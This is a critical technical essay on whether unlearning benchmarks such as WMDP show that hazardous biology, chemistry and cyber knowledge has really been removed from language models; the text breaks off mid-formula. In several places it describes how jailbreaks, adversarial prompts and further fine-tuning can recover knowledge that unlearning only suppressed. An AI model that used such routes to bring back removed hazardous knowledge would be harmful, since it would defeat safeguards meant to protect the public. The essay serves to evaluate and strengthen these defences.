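# Do hazardous-knowledge unlearning tests measure what they claim to measure?

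## What an unlearning score is meant to show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge. Researchers first worked on it because of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but deleting the data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Training a new model without the data would solve this, but no developer of a large language model wants to pay for that with every request, so researchers look for ways to edit the finished model instead. More recently, some have used the same methods to try to remove knowledge that could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. They usually report success as a fall in accuracy on a public multiple-choice test.

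Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, define the goal by means of a comparison. Imagine a second model, retrained on everything except the unwanted data, and write $p^*$ for the distribution of its outputs. The unlearned model should come as close to this as the method allows:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p_u$ is the output distribution of the unlearned model, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the method can reach, and $D$ is a measure of distance between two distributions. The unlearned model should contain no more knowledge of the unwanted material than the retrained model would, and it should keep all its other abilities, which researchers call its utility. In practice, a developer needs two datasets: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge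 to keep. The base model is the model before unlearning.

Training a model to refuse hazardous requests is much easier than removing hazardous knowledge from its weights, but the knowledge remains. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the refusal) can bring it out, and so can a little further training through a company's fine-tuning service. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data requires retraining from scratch, and later fine-tuning can put the material back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a company could instead apply unlearning just before it deploys a model, so that even a successful jailbreak could not extract the knowledge. Their proposal is for models that users reach only through a company's interface. They concede that a malicious user can easily reteach the knowledge to a model with downloadable weights.

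The whole argument depends on the knowledge being gone, and somebody has to measure whether it is.

### The making of WMDP

Nobody can responsibly publish a long list of dangerous questions with their answers, which would be the obvious way to measure a model's hazardous knowledge. Before 2024, the large AI companies and government institutes mostly kept such tests private, so outside researchers had no shared test for comparing methods. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, was an attempt to solve this problem with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that one cannot measure or publish directly.

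Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science that a model should keep, expert material in the middle, and details that would directly help an attacker. Their questions come from the middle level, and each covers something they regard as a precursor, neighbour or component of the withheld material. For instance, research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to designing new ones, and a cyberweapon has several components that one can ask about separately. They hope that a model that loses the middle level will also lose much of the top one.

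The questions are based on a threat model for each of three domains, which sets out the steps an attacker would have to go through. The biology questions follow a cycle of ideas, design, construction and testing, and concentrate on agents that spread from person to person. Coverage is deliberately thin in places. For example, the questions on releasing an agent cover historical weapons programmes but not potential pandemic pathogens. The cyber questions follow an attack from reconnaissance, through finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, to the break-in and what comes after. They give particular weight to finding weaknesses and building tools because attackers often find that part hardest. In chemistry, the steps are procurement, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment.

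Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Domain experts then flagged any question they judged dangerous, and the authors dropped it immediately. In biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns were, two further experts checked every question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers helped check the resulting set against United States export controls.

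The first version of the benchmark, from early 2024, had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Although more than half of the questions are on cybersecurity, most later work on unlearning reports results on the biology part.

The better the safety filter works, the further the surviving questions are from the knowledge people are worried about. The benchmark could not be published without this drawback, and some of the removed biology questions were kept private to check how much it matters.

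### From a question to a percentage

For each question, the testing software builds a prompt from a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The prompt contains no worked examples. The model then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The software takes whichever of the four letters has the highest logit as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Li and colleagues used a standard software package, lm-evaluation-harness, to keep the prompts uniform, since language models' scores are sensitive to a prompt's wording and layout. Random guessing gives 25%, the chance level.

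This procedure always produces an answer, because one of the four logits is always the largest. Even a model that would refuse the question in conversation or reply with nonsense gets a score.

The check on utility works in the same way. MMLU is a four-choice test over 57 school, university and professional subjects, and the software runs it on both the base model and the unlearned model. If accuracy on WMDP falls to around 25% while accuracy on MMLU hardly changes, the usual reading is that the method has removed the hazardous knowledge and kept the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* also tests whether the unlearned model can still hold a conversation, using MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations in which another language model (here GPT-4) grades the replies.

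### How the methods produce the fall

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve unlearning methods and begin from a single training objective that covers them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The weights of the model are $\theta$, the forget set is $D_f$ and the retain set is $D_r$. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is small when the model does badly on the forget set, by the method's definition of "badly". The retain loss $\ell_r$ is small when the model still does well on the retain set. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight on retention relative to forgetting. The choices for the retain loss are fairly conventional, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for drifting away from the base model on it. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which has three common versions.

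RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes on to the next. Before training starts, the method draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one and keeps it fixed. The forget loss is then the squared distance, averaged over the tokens of the forget text, between the activations of the updated model at one chosen layer and a scaled-up copy of that vector:

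$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

with $L$ the number of tokens in the text and $c$ the scale. The retain loss is the squared distance between the updated activations and those of the base model on harmless text, for which the authors took Wikipedia articles. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. An early version of the paper used a different direction, under the name CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). There the authors computed a "control vector" from the model itself, by taking its activations on prompts that cast it as a novice in a hazardous topic and subtracting those on prompts that cast it as an expert. RMU gives this up, and the random direction that replaces it has no meaning at all. One could describe CUT, at a stretch, as making the model think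 like a novice. RMU is closer to jamming a signal, and the authors' own explanation is that very large activations in the early layers are difficult for the later layers to process.

NPO (Negative Preference Optimization) works on probabilities. It is derived from gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set to make the text less and less likely. Gradient ascent tends to wreck the model because it has no built-in stopping point. NPO compares the probability that the updated model gives to a piece of forget text with the probability that the base model gave it. If $r$ is the first probability divided by the second, the NPO loss for that text simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $r$ is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. As $r$ shrinks, NPO pushes less, while gradient ascent keeps pushing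 with the same force however improbable the text has become. Ren and colleagues report a proof that NPO drives the model away from its starting point exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

Refusal training, often labeled IDK for "I don't know", is the simplest method. The developer pairs questions from the forget set with replies that decline to answer, then trains the model on these pairs in the usual way. The loss does not act directly on the knowledge. Whether refusal training counts as unlearning depends on whether unlearning requires removing the knowledge or only stopping the model from showing it. Researchers include it in comparisons either way, and it is a useful check on a measurement because a good test of removal should distinguish refusal from actual removal.

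### The 2024 result

The first results with WMDP set the pattern for much of the later work. They are for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, which is small and old by present standards. Li and colleagues tried to remove biology and cyber knowledge but left chemistry alone, because they were unsure whether removing it would improve safety enough to justify the damage to general ability. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for MT-Bench, where it gives the average grade. The base model appears twice because the CUT rows come from the first version of the paper and the RMU rows from the later one.

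| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (first version) | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| After CUT (first version) | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Base model (later version) | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After RMU (later version) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

On biology, the base model had beaten random guessing by 40.5 points, and CUT removed 36.2 of them. On cyber, the advantage had been much smaller, about 18 points, and CUT removed all of it. Accuracy on MMLU fell by a point and a half. This looked like a breakthrough in comparison with three older methods. The best of them on biology, SCRUB, only brought accuracy down to 43.4%. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 6.6 points and left the model with a grade of 1.43 on MT-Bench, which suggests that it could barely hold a conversation.

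In the two rows for the base model, the MMLU score differs by 0.4 points between the versions of the paper, even though this model had not undergone unlearning. Presumably some detail of the testing changed. The difference is small, but the reported loss of utility is only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

### From the row to the claim

Such a table raises the question of what psychologists call construct validity. A test has construct validity if its score is evidence about what it is meant to measure, which is often something nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 445 benchmarks for language models. It breaks each benchmark down into a phenomenon (what one wants to know about), a task that stands for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. Only 53.4% of the articles reviewed offered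 any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. For WMDP, the phenomenon is the hazardous knowledge in a model, the task is a set of four-choice questions, the metric is how often the model's top-ranked letter is correct, and the claim after unlearning is that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

Scores are harder to interpret for unlearning than for an ordinary benchmark because the evidence is a low score. A model that scores 80% on difficult questions must have got the answers from somewhere, but one that scores 27% may either lack the knowledge or have it and fail to choose the right letter. Li and colleagues argue that a low score on WMDP probably means a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. This seems reasonable for an unmodified model, but it is much less obvious for one that has just been through training designed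 to disrupt how it handles these topics.

To get from a row like the one for CUT to the claim that the model has lost its dangerous knowledge, and only that, one has to accept all of the following:

1. The accuracy fell because the model forgot the material. It didn't fall merely because the training upset the model's way of choosing between four letters when a prompt mentions viruses or exploits.

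2. An accuracy near 25% is what an ignorant model would get. Strictly, one would want to know the floor, the score of a model that never had the knowledge, and this may lie above 25% if some options give themselves away. No retrained model exists for comparison in the WMDP experiments. Two other benchmarks make the comparison possible by first teaching the model the material that it will later have to forget. TOFU does this with the profiles of invented authors. MUSE does it with news articles and Harry Potter text. In exchange they give up realism, because knowledge that a model picked up in a brief round of fine-tuning may not sit in it in the same way as knowledge from its original training.

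3. A model that cannot pick out the right answer also cannot write it down when somebody asks an open question. Fan and colleagues doubt that multiple-choice accuracy is a safe guide here, and conclude that it often overstates the success of unlearning.

4. The knowledge is absent and not just out of reach. Li and colleagues saw this gap and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the internal activations, on models that had gone through RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which counts in favour of removal. But the authors also write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it alters only three layers, and in an experiment with CUT some further training on cybersecurity text brought the lost cyber score back. Ren and colleagues class RMU among the methods that suppress knowledge and NPO among those that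 aim to remove it, so on their account the best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge was never a removal method.

5. The loss extends to the whole subject and not only to what the questions happen to ask. The biology forget set includes the very papers from which the experts wrote the WMDP questions, so the training text and the test are closely related from the start.

6. A model that has lost the publishable questions has also lost the details that the authors held back.

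7. MMLU would have registered any serious damage elsewhere. An average over 57 subjects can stay almost level while one of them collapses, and in the 2024 results the virology questions within MMLU did collapse.

8. The row is typical of the method. Li and colleagues searched over layers, lengths of training and loss weights, and a published row is one outcome of such a search. Error bars would help, but among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

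9. Losing the knowledge makes the model less useful to an attacker. This takes us outside the test altogether. As Li and colleagues admit, a multiple-choice question doesn't show whether a model would give timely and useful help to someone planning an attack, and some hazards may only come to light when a model works through a long task from beginning to end. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

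## From publishable questions to withheld hazardous details

WMDP serves its purpose only if a model that forgets the published questions also forgets the details that the authors held back. The public benchmark can't test this because it leaves those details out. Li and colleagues therefore rely on the three ways the published knowledge can relate to the withheld knowledge, as a precursor, neighbour or component, and illustrate each with a different domain.

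### Precursors, neighbours and components

In the biology example, work on existing pathogens is the precursor to designing new ones. This fits the way students learn, since a student who has forgotten the introductory course will struggle with the advanced one. Unlearning the basics would also hinder a model that worked out the advanced material from them for each answer. But a model may also have memorised an advanced result from a document that states it outright, without learning what the result builds on, and in that case unlearning the basics would not remove the result.

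Li and colleagues suspect that their biology questions contain a disproportionate number of memorised facts, since many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model can forget an isolated fact of this kind without losing any other knowledge.

If a model does reason from the precursor to the dangerous detail, its ability to reason may survive unlearning, and a user can supply the missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

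In chemistry, the publishable questions are neighbours of the withheld ones. Questions about procurement or synthesis range from harmless to very dangerous, so the authors collected ones close to the boundary. Two neighbouring facts needn't depend on each other, and a chemist may know either one without the other. Forgetting the publishable fact implies forgetting the withheld one only if the unlearning method removes whole regions of knowledge, and such a method will probably remove some harmless neighbours too.

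A side experiment in *The WMDP Benchmark* suggests how far such losses spread. Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B forget whole MMLU subjects, using openly licensed textbooks as the forget set, and then tested it on a closely related subject it should have kept. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Subject to forget | Base | CUT | RMU | Related subject to keep | Base | CUT | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
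| Law | 56.7 | 22.9 | 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 | 32.4 | 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 | 29.0 | 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 | 36.8 | 41.2 |
| Physics | 38.8 | 22.2 | 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 | 33.5 | 29.2 |

Unlearning law also removed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence. The model retained more of its econometrics. In mathematics, the base model scored less than ten points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. CUT lowered it by about one point, while RMU removed more than half of the margin above guessing. How far unlearning spreads to a related subject evidently depends on the subject and the method, so one can't assume the same spread for a new pair of topics.

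The authors fairly count the larger of these losses as a lack of precision, but the same numbers would have been evidence that the proxy works if jurisprudence had been the dangerous subject and law its publishable neighbour. The argument from neighbours relies on the same spillover that the utility check is supposed to penalise. A method could satisfy both the argument and the check only if it could distinguish dangerous neighbours from harmless ones, and Li and colleagues say that RMU, with Wikipedia as its retain set, cannot determine exactly what to remove and what to keep.

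The inference from components applies to cybersecurity. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and does not work without all three. This looks like the safest of the inferences because a model would have to lose only one necessary part, but an attacker can get that part elsewhere. Li and colleagues note that once somebody has packaged an exploit into a framework, attackers with much less skill can use it. Losing one component also does not remove the model's knowledge of the others, or of how to fit them together. At best, then, the argument shows that the model has become less useful to an attacker, and gives little reason to think that it has lost the withheld details.

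### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues did test the proxy directly once, using the 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive and kept private. They used the same four-option format and the same method of reading off the answer as for WMDP. In the first version of the paper, they tested two models with CUT, and accuracy on the private set was similar to accuracy on the public set both before and after unlearning. The later version repeats the test with RMU on Zephyr-7B alone and reports the same outcome. Judging by that model's public biology scores, its private score must have fallen from roughly the sixties to around thirty percent.

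Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. On the project's website, they make the stronger claim that unlearning the public material "successfully removes model knowledge" on the private questions too.

The result rules out the worst case, in which a method trained on publishable text leaves the model just as able to answer the more dangerous questions. It is much weaker evidence that the proxy would hold for other methods or for knowledge less closely related to that text.

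One reason is that the set has only 122 questions. For an accuracy of 31%, the usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is about eight points either way. If the observed private score was 31%, the true figure could have been 39%, which would still be consistent with the word "similar" but would mean the model had kept more than a third of its original lead over guessing.

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered the withheld questions about as well as the published ones, so they can't have been much harder for it. They were probably the same kind of question, perhaps often from the same kind of paper, and a reviewer had judged them a little too sensitive to print. Reviewers relied on their own ideas of the risk, without a common threshold. The 122 withheld questions test knowledge that is only slightly too hazardous to publish. We learn much less from them about far more hazardous knowledge,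 such as the smallpox "cookbook" in the top level of the paper's diagram of hazard levels.

More important, both sets of questions come from the same project and share a format and a domain, and the methods were broad by design. For biology, the topics named in CUT's prompts were WMDP's own question categories. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* explains that CUT removes a model's knowledge of entire topics because collecting the hazardous details in order to remove them would risk their being leaked or stolen.

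In virology, CUT removed more than hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Its accuracy on college biology fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%, and on WMDP's chemistry questions, which were not a target, it fell by less than four points. CUT seems to have removed a broad area of knowledge that includes viruses but not most of the rest of biology. Accuracy on any withheld questions in that area would have fallen too, whether or not they were closely related to the public ones, so such a drop would show only that CUT is broad. A more precise method that removed the content of the public questions but spared introductory virology might leave knowledge of the withheld answers intact, and neither version of the test addresses that case.

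The private set also covers only biology. The arguments from neighbours and from components rely on chemistry and cyber examples, but the paper has no private set for either field. Yet when Li and colleagues explain the benchmark's design, they cite this experiment, which compares one set of multiple-choice answers with another, as an empirical demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use.

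### A test that could separate the explanations

There are two explanations for the fall on the private questions. Either the withheld knowledge depends on the public knowledge, or the method damaged everything nearby. To separate them, one needs methods that differ in precision and a third set of questions, harmless ones on the same topics. For each set, let $f$ be the share of the base model's lead over guessing that unlearning removes:

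$$f = \frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - 25}$$

where $a$ is accuracy in percent. For CUT on Zephyr-7B, $f$ is 0.89 on the public biology questions and 1.08 on MMLU virology (a value above 1 means that the model ended below chance). The harmless questions suffered at least as much as the target, so the result on the private set can't favour either explanation.

One would therefore run many methods, each at several strengths, and fit

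$$f_{\text{withheld}} = \alpha\, f_{\text{public}} + \beta\, f_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the proxy argument is right, $\alpha$ should be large, and scores on the withheld questions should fall even under methods that spare the harmless ones. A large $\beta$ and a small $\alpha$ would mean that scores on the withheld questions fall only when scores on the whole topic do. The estimate depends on finding methods that affect the two terms on the right differently. If every method in the study is as broad as CUT, the terms will rise and fall together, and the fit won't be able to separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$.

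Two extreme cases would help check the set-up. A developer could train a model to fail each public question individually, which should not be expected to affect its answers to the withheld ones. People with access to the withheld material could also use it directly as the forget set, which would show what a deliberate loss of that knowledge looks like.

A good study would also use withheld questions from a different team, in more than one format and graded by hazard. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers include several of WMDP's authors, has material of this kind. Its tests range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that could be turned into weapons. Some require the model to select every correct answer from a list, and others require a written answer that graders mark against a rubric. The holders of such questions could run other people's models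 on them and publish only the values of $f$.

The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would make a valuable comparison because they were never trained on the material and weren't disrupted afterwards. But the filtering was also imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to filter too much rather than too little, and their strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training. Its list of forbidden terms came from WMDP's own biology forget set. It would again be better to compare several filters, some much narrower than this one.

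Even the score on the public questions reflects both direct removal of knowledge in the forget set and spillover to knowledge outside it. *The WMDP Benchmark* treats the forget set as a sample from a wider field, and *SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, reports that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge outside the forget set.

### What high and low scores are worth

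Li and colleagues claim that a low WMDP score is a sign of missing knowledge, but that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. This reasoning works if the public knowledge being tested is necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous knowledge. Precursors meet that condition, provided that the model really derives the dangerous knowledge from them. Neighbours don't, because the dangerous knowledge doesn't depend on them.

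The cautious half of the claim, about high scores, fits what some developers say. Anthropic has written that its models were nearing, and sometimes exceeding, human experts on several tests of potentially dangerous biological knowledge when they could not do science autonomously at an expert level. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers questions on bioweapons knowledge, trials of how much a model helps people acquire such a weapon, red-teaming by experts, and long virology tasks. The company could not rule out, from these evaluations together, that Opus 4 would give the kind of help its stricter safeguards are meant to guard against, and it released the model under those safeguards.

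The cybersecurity part of Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) has separate headings for knowledge-based evaluations and agentic capabilities, meaning what a model can do when it acts over many steps.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists WMDP among the tests that developers use, but rates the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory troubleshooting, as substantially more informative. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on that test's questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

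According to MCNAIR's external assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with a basic technical background significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. For the newest models, the company now asks whether they can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The reviewers recommend more evaluations that people run themselves, along with independent risk assessments.

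The points above concern models that score well, but an unlearning result depends on a low score showing that a model knows little of the withheld details. The best support for that inference comes from unaltered models. In the first version of the paper, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology questions, Yi-34B 76.3% and GPT-4 81.6%. It seems likely that a stronger model also knows more of the withheld details, since it has taken in more of the scientific literature in general. If so, both kinds of knowledge rise together because they have a common cause, and a low score on the questions is a fair sign that a model knows little of the withheld details.

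Unlearning is further training that lowers a model's score on the publishable questions, but the model has still read everything it read before. That score may track knowledge of the withheld details across models that haven't undergone unlearning, but this correlation doesn't tell us whether lowering the score also reduces that knowledge.

The distinction matters because Li and colleagues suggest that models scoring above some threshold could be given a more thorough evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. This is a sensible way to save effort with models that have not undergone unlearning. But an unlearned model could score below the threshold while still retaining the withheld details, and would then miss the evaluation that might have found them.

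### The case for publishable proxies

Li and colleagues point out that the large developers' private tests cover only a few specific routes to harm, so a model can do badly on all of them and still be dangerous in some other way. A public set of several thousand questions is broader, and anyone can repeat the measurement.

Most laboratories also have to start unlearning with publishable text, because more hazardous text could leak or be stolen. Whatever the test looks like, the method therefore has to remove withheld knowledge by training on publishable text. A public test can at least show whether the method has removed the publishable knowledge it trained on. If it hasn't, there is little reason to trust it to remove withheld knowledge. The three older methods in the 2024 comparison fell well short of removing even the publishable knowledge.

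However, the ideal outcome would look like a failure on WMDP. If a developer with secure access to the withheld details removed only those, the model would keep all the knowledge that is safe to publish, so its WMDP score wouldn't change.

The proxy is easier to defend for broad methods. Li and colleagues argue that some hazardous topics, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, have little value for ordinary biology or for countermeasures, so a model can lose them entirely. They also propose that approved researchers should keep access to the base model. Under those conditions the spillover does limited harm, and it is why a low score on the public questions is evidence about the withheld ones. That evidence weakens as methods become more precise. Anyone who develops a method precise enough to spare introductory virology would have to run the withheld questions again, because the existing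 results come from methods that did not spare it.

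## Training text, test questions and held-out knowledge

The 122 withheld questions were meant to test unlearned models on something other than the text used to unlearn them (the forget set). Most published scores come from tests closer to that text, and what a low score means depends on the type of test. Some tests use the same items the developer used for unlearning, others use new questions from the same field, and a few cover knowledge that is implied by the forget set or related to it.

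### Same items, new items and connected knowledge

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the usual example of a test that reuses the training items. It provides 200 invented author profiles with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, and some of the profiles serve as the forget set. A developer trains the model to forget those pairs and then asks it the same questions. The standard forget sets cover 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) runs its robustness tests on the 1% set, which has only 40 pairs about two of the invented authors.

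Right answers after unlearning show that it has failed, but wrong answers tell us much less, because the model may have forgotten the two biographies or may only have stopped completing forty particular sentences. *ReLearn* (2025) contrasts TOFU in this respect with KnowUnDo, a benchmark with a separate validation set. A simpler precaution is to write the test questions in a different format from the training text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran unlearning on facts written as plain sentences and then tested the same facts with four-choice questions.

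WMDP normally tests new items, because the forget set consists of documents and the test consists of questions. But a developer can also put the questions in the forget set. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained one model with NPO on WMDP's biology questions and another with RMU on the biology documents. Once questions are in the forget set, they can no longer test whether forgetting has spread to new ones, and it would be unfair to compare the model's score on them with that of a model that wasn't trained on them.

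Some of the new items also repeat one another. Deeb and Roger found a WMDP cyber question that appears twice word for word, pairs of questions that differ only in phrasing, and groups that follow a template. They filtered the 3,260 biology and cyber questions for overlap and kept 785, although they say most of those discarded were false positives because they made the filter deliberately strict.

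A lower score on new questions shows that forgetting has spread beyond the training text, as WMDP's designers intend, but it doesn't show how. The model may have lost facts that the text and the questions share, or it may now handle the whole topic badly.

A test on connected knowledge asks for something that a model could work out from the forgotten facts, or for something next to them. It can reveal a fact that the model no longer states but still uses. The desired result varies, however. A model that has truly forgotten a fact should also fail on its consequences, but it should keep harmless neighbouring facts. (Queries that mix material to forget with material to keep, as in *BLUR* (2025), mainly test for collateral damage.)

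### How much of WMDP the forget text covers

In an appendix, *SHRED* (May 2026) tries to estimate how many WMDP questions a model could have learned to answer from the forget text. It took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, dropped the very common ones, and searched the forget text for the rest. It found at least one of the remaining words for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cyber questions.

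Two texts can share a word without containing the same information, so the authors read five of the cyber matches and found that four were coincidences. One correct answer, about password storage in Windows, contained the word "special", which the search had matched to "specially" in a passage about graphics memory on Android phones. Another correct answer used "address" for a location in a program's memory, while the matching document was about the hardware addresses of network cards. The only real match was for a question about a command in a hacking tool, but the document shows the command with a different setting, so a model would have to work out the answer by analogy.

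The paper concludes that a model could have learned roughly 10–15% of the WMDP cyber questions from the forget text. That estimate is high, since only one of the five matches checked was real, and one fifth of the 46.1% match rate is about 9%. The bigger problem is that five matches are too few to support such a narrow range. The 95% confidence interval for the share of real matches runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which translates to between almost none and a third of all the cyber questions. The five were also the first matches, not a random sample.

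The word search can also miss real overlap. Feng and colleagues print a WMDP biology question that asks which animal a study of kidney disease used, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as the options. None of these words has seven letters, so the search would find no match even if the forget text contained the study itself. *SHRED* didn't inspect any biology matches, but we have better evidence of overlap in biology than shared words, because the forget set includes papers that the experts used to write the questions.

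Suppose that the upper estimate of 15% is right. In the 2024 results, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber accuracy from 44.0% to 28.2%, a fall of 15.8 points. Even if the base model had answered every covered question correctly, forgetting all of them would have cost only

$$0.15 \times (100 - 25) \approx 11 \text{ points.}$$

If the model had answered 44% of the covered questions correctly, as it did for the cyber questions overall, the loss would have been about 3 points, and the rest of the fall must have come from questions that the forget text doesn't cover. *SHRED*'s method, which targets the most informative words in the forget text, lowered cyber accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. This fits that estimate, though the paper's authors have some interest in an explanation that excuses a weak result. But if the true coverage were a third, near the top of the interval, the covered questions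 alone could in principle account for RMU's whole fall.

The authors attribute this to methods like RMU disrupting the model's reasoning about a whole domain, whether or not the forget text contained the relevant knowledge. Similarly, Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than a form of gradient ascent when the unlearning text was related to the test questions but didn't necessarily contain the same facts. They suggest that forgetting generalises more with RMU.

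This spread may be what a developer wants, since the WMDP paper treats the forget set as a sample from a wider field. But it makes a large fall in score harder to interpret. One of the five inspected questions asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to trace step by step. No document in the forget text could supply that answer. If an unlearned model starts to fail such questions, it has lost an ability, or at least the use of it on prompts of this kind. A method that scores better than another on WMDP may therefore have removed more knowledge or just done more damage to the model's abilities in the domain.

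### The coreset effect

If the fall comes mostly from a change in how the model handles the whole domain, the choice of documents shouldn't matter much. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much of the forget set a developer needs. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They drew a random 5% of the forget set five times and trained Zephyr-7B on each draw for longer than usual. The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from their scores. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.5% on MMLU.

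| Method and target | WMDP before | WMDP, full forget set | WMDP, random 5% | MMLU, full forget set | MMLU, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.7 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| NPO, biology | 64.7 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| RMU, cyber | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| NPO, cyber | 44.5 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 57.2 |

The 5% samples do about as well as the full set. More elaborate ways of choosing the documents rarely outperform a random sample by more than random samples differ from each other.

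RMU normally passes through the forget set once, but with 1% of the set it needed more than 70 passes to reach a comparable score. That is roughly as much training as one pass through most of the full set. Apparently a method needs a certain amount of training on the topic, but not many different documents.

Pal and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in the 5% sample most related to biosecurity, and ran RMU on these words alone, in their original order. Accuracy fell by most of the amount it had fallen with the whole 5% sample. The keywords alone don't contain most of the facts in the text, so if unlearning on them lowers accuracy on several hundred questions, the model has probably learned to respond differently to a vocabulary. The words needn't be very dangerous. One forget-set passage printed in the paper is about common bacteria in urine samples, and all three models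 (unlearned on the full set, the 5% sample and the keywords) continued it with nonsense.

Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect arises because the documents in these forget sets are strongly correlated, and that it would shrink a good deal if they were independent. This is plausible for WMDP, where many papers cover the same few topics. It is less plausible for MUSE, where they also found the effect, because that test checks whether the model can continue the forget text word for word, and the exact wording of one news article doesn't follow from the wording of another. It seems more likely that unlearning changed how the model continues text of this sort in general.

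The coreset effect could also be useful, since a developer never has all the hazardous text and must work from a sample. Adversarial prompts restored about as much accuracy in the models unlearned on 5% of the text as in the model unlearned on the full set. Blending the weights of the two kinds of model in varying proportions hardly changed the WMDP score, which suggests that both kinds of training had made much the same change. But in some experiments, later training on unrelated material such as school mathematics restored the lost score faster in models unlearned on the small sample, so two models with the same WMDP score can differ in how lasting the forgetting is.

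### Facts that don't give each other away

So far, nothing separates a model that has lost a fact from one that fails to produce it. Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the weights it leaves behind would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

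$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

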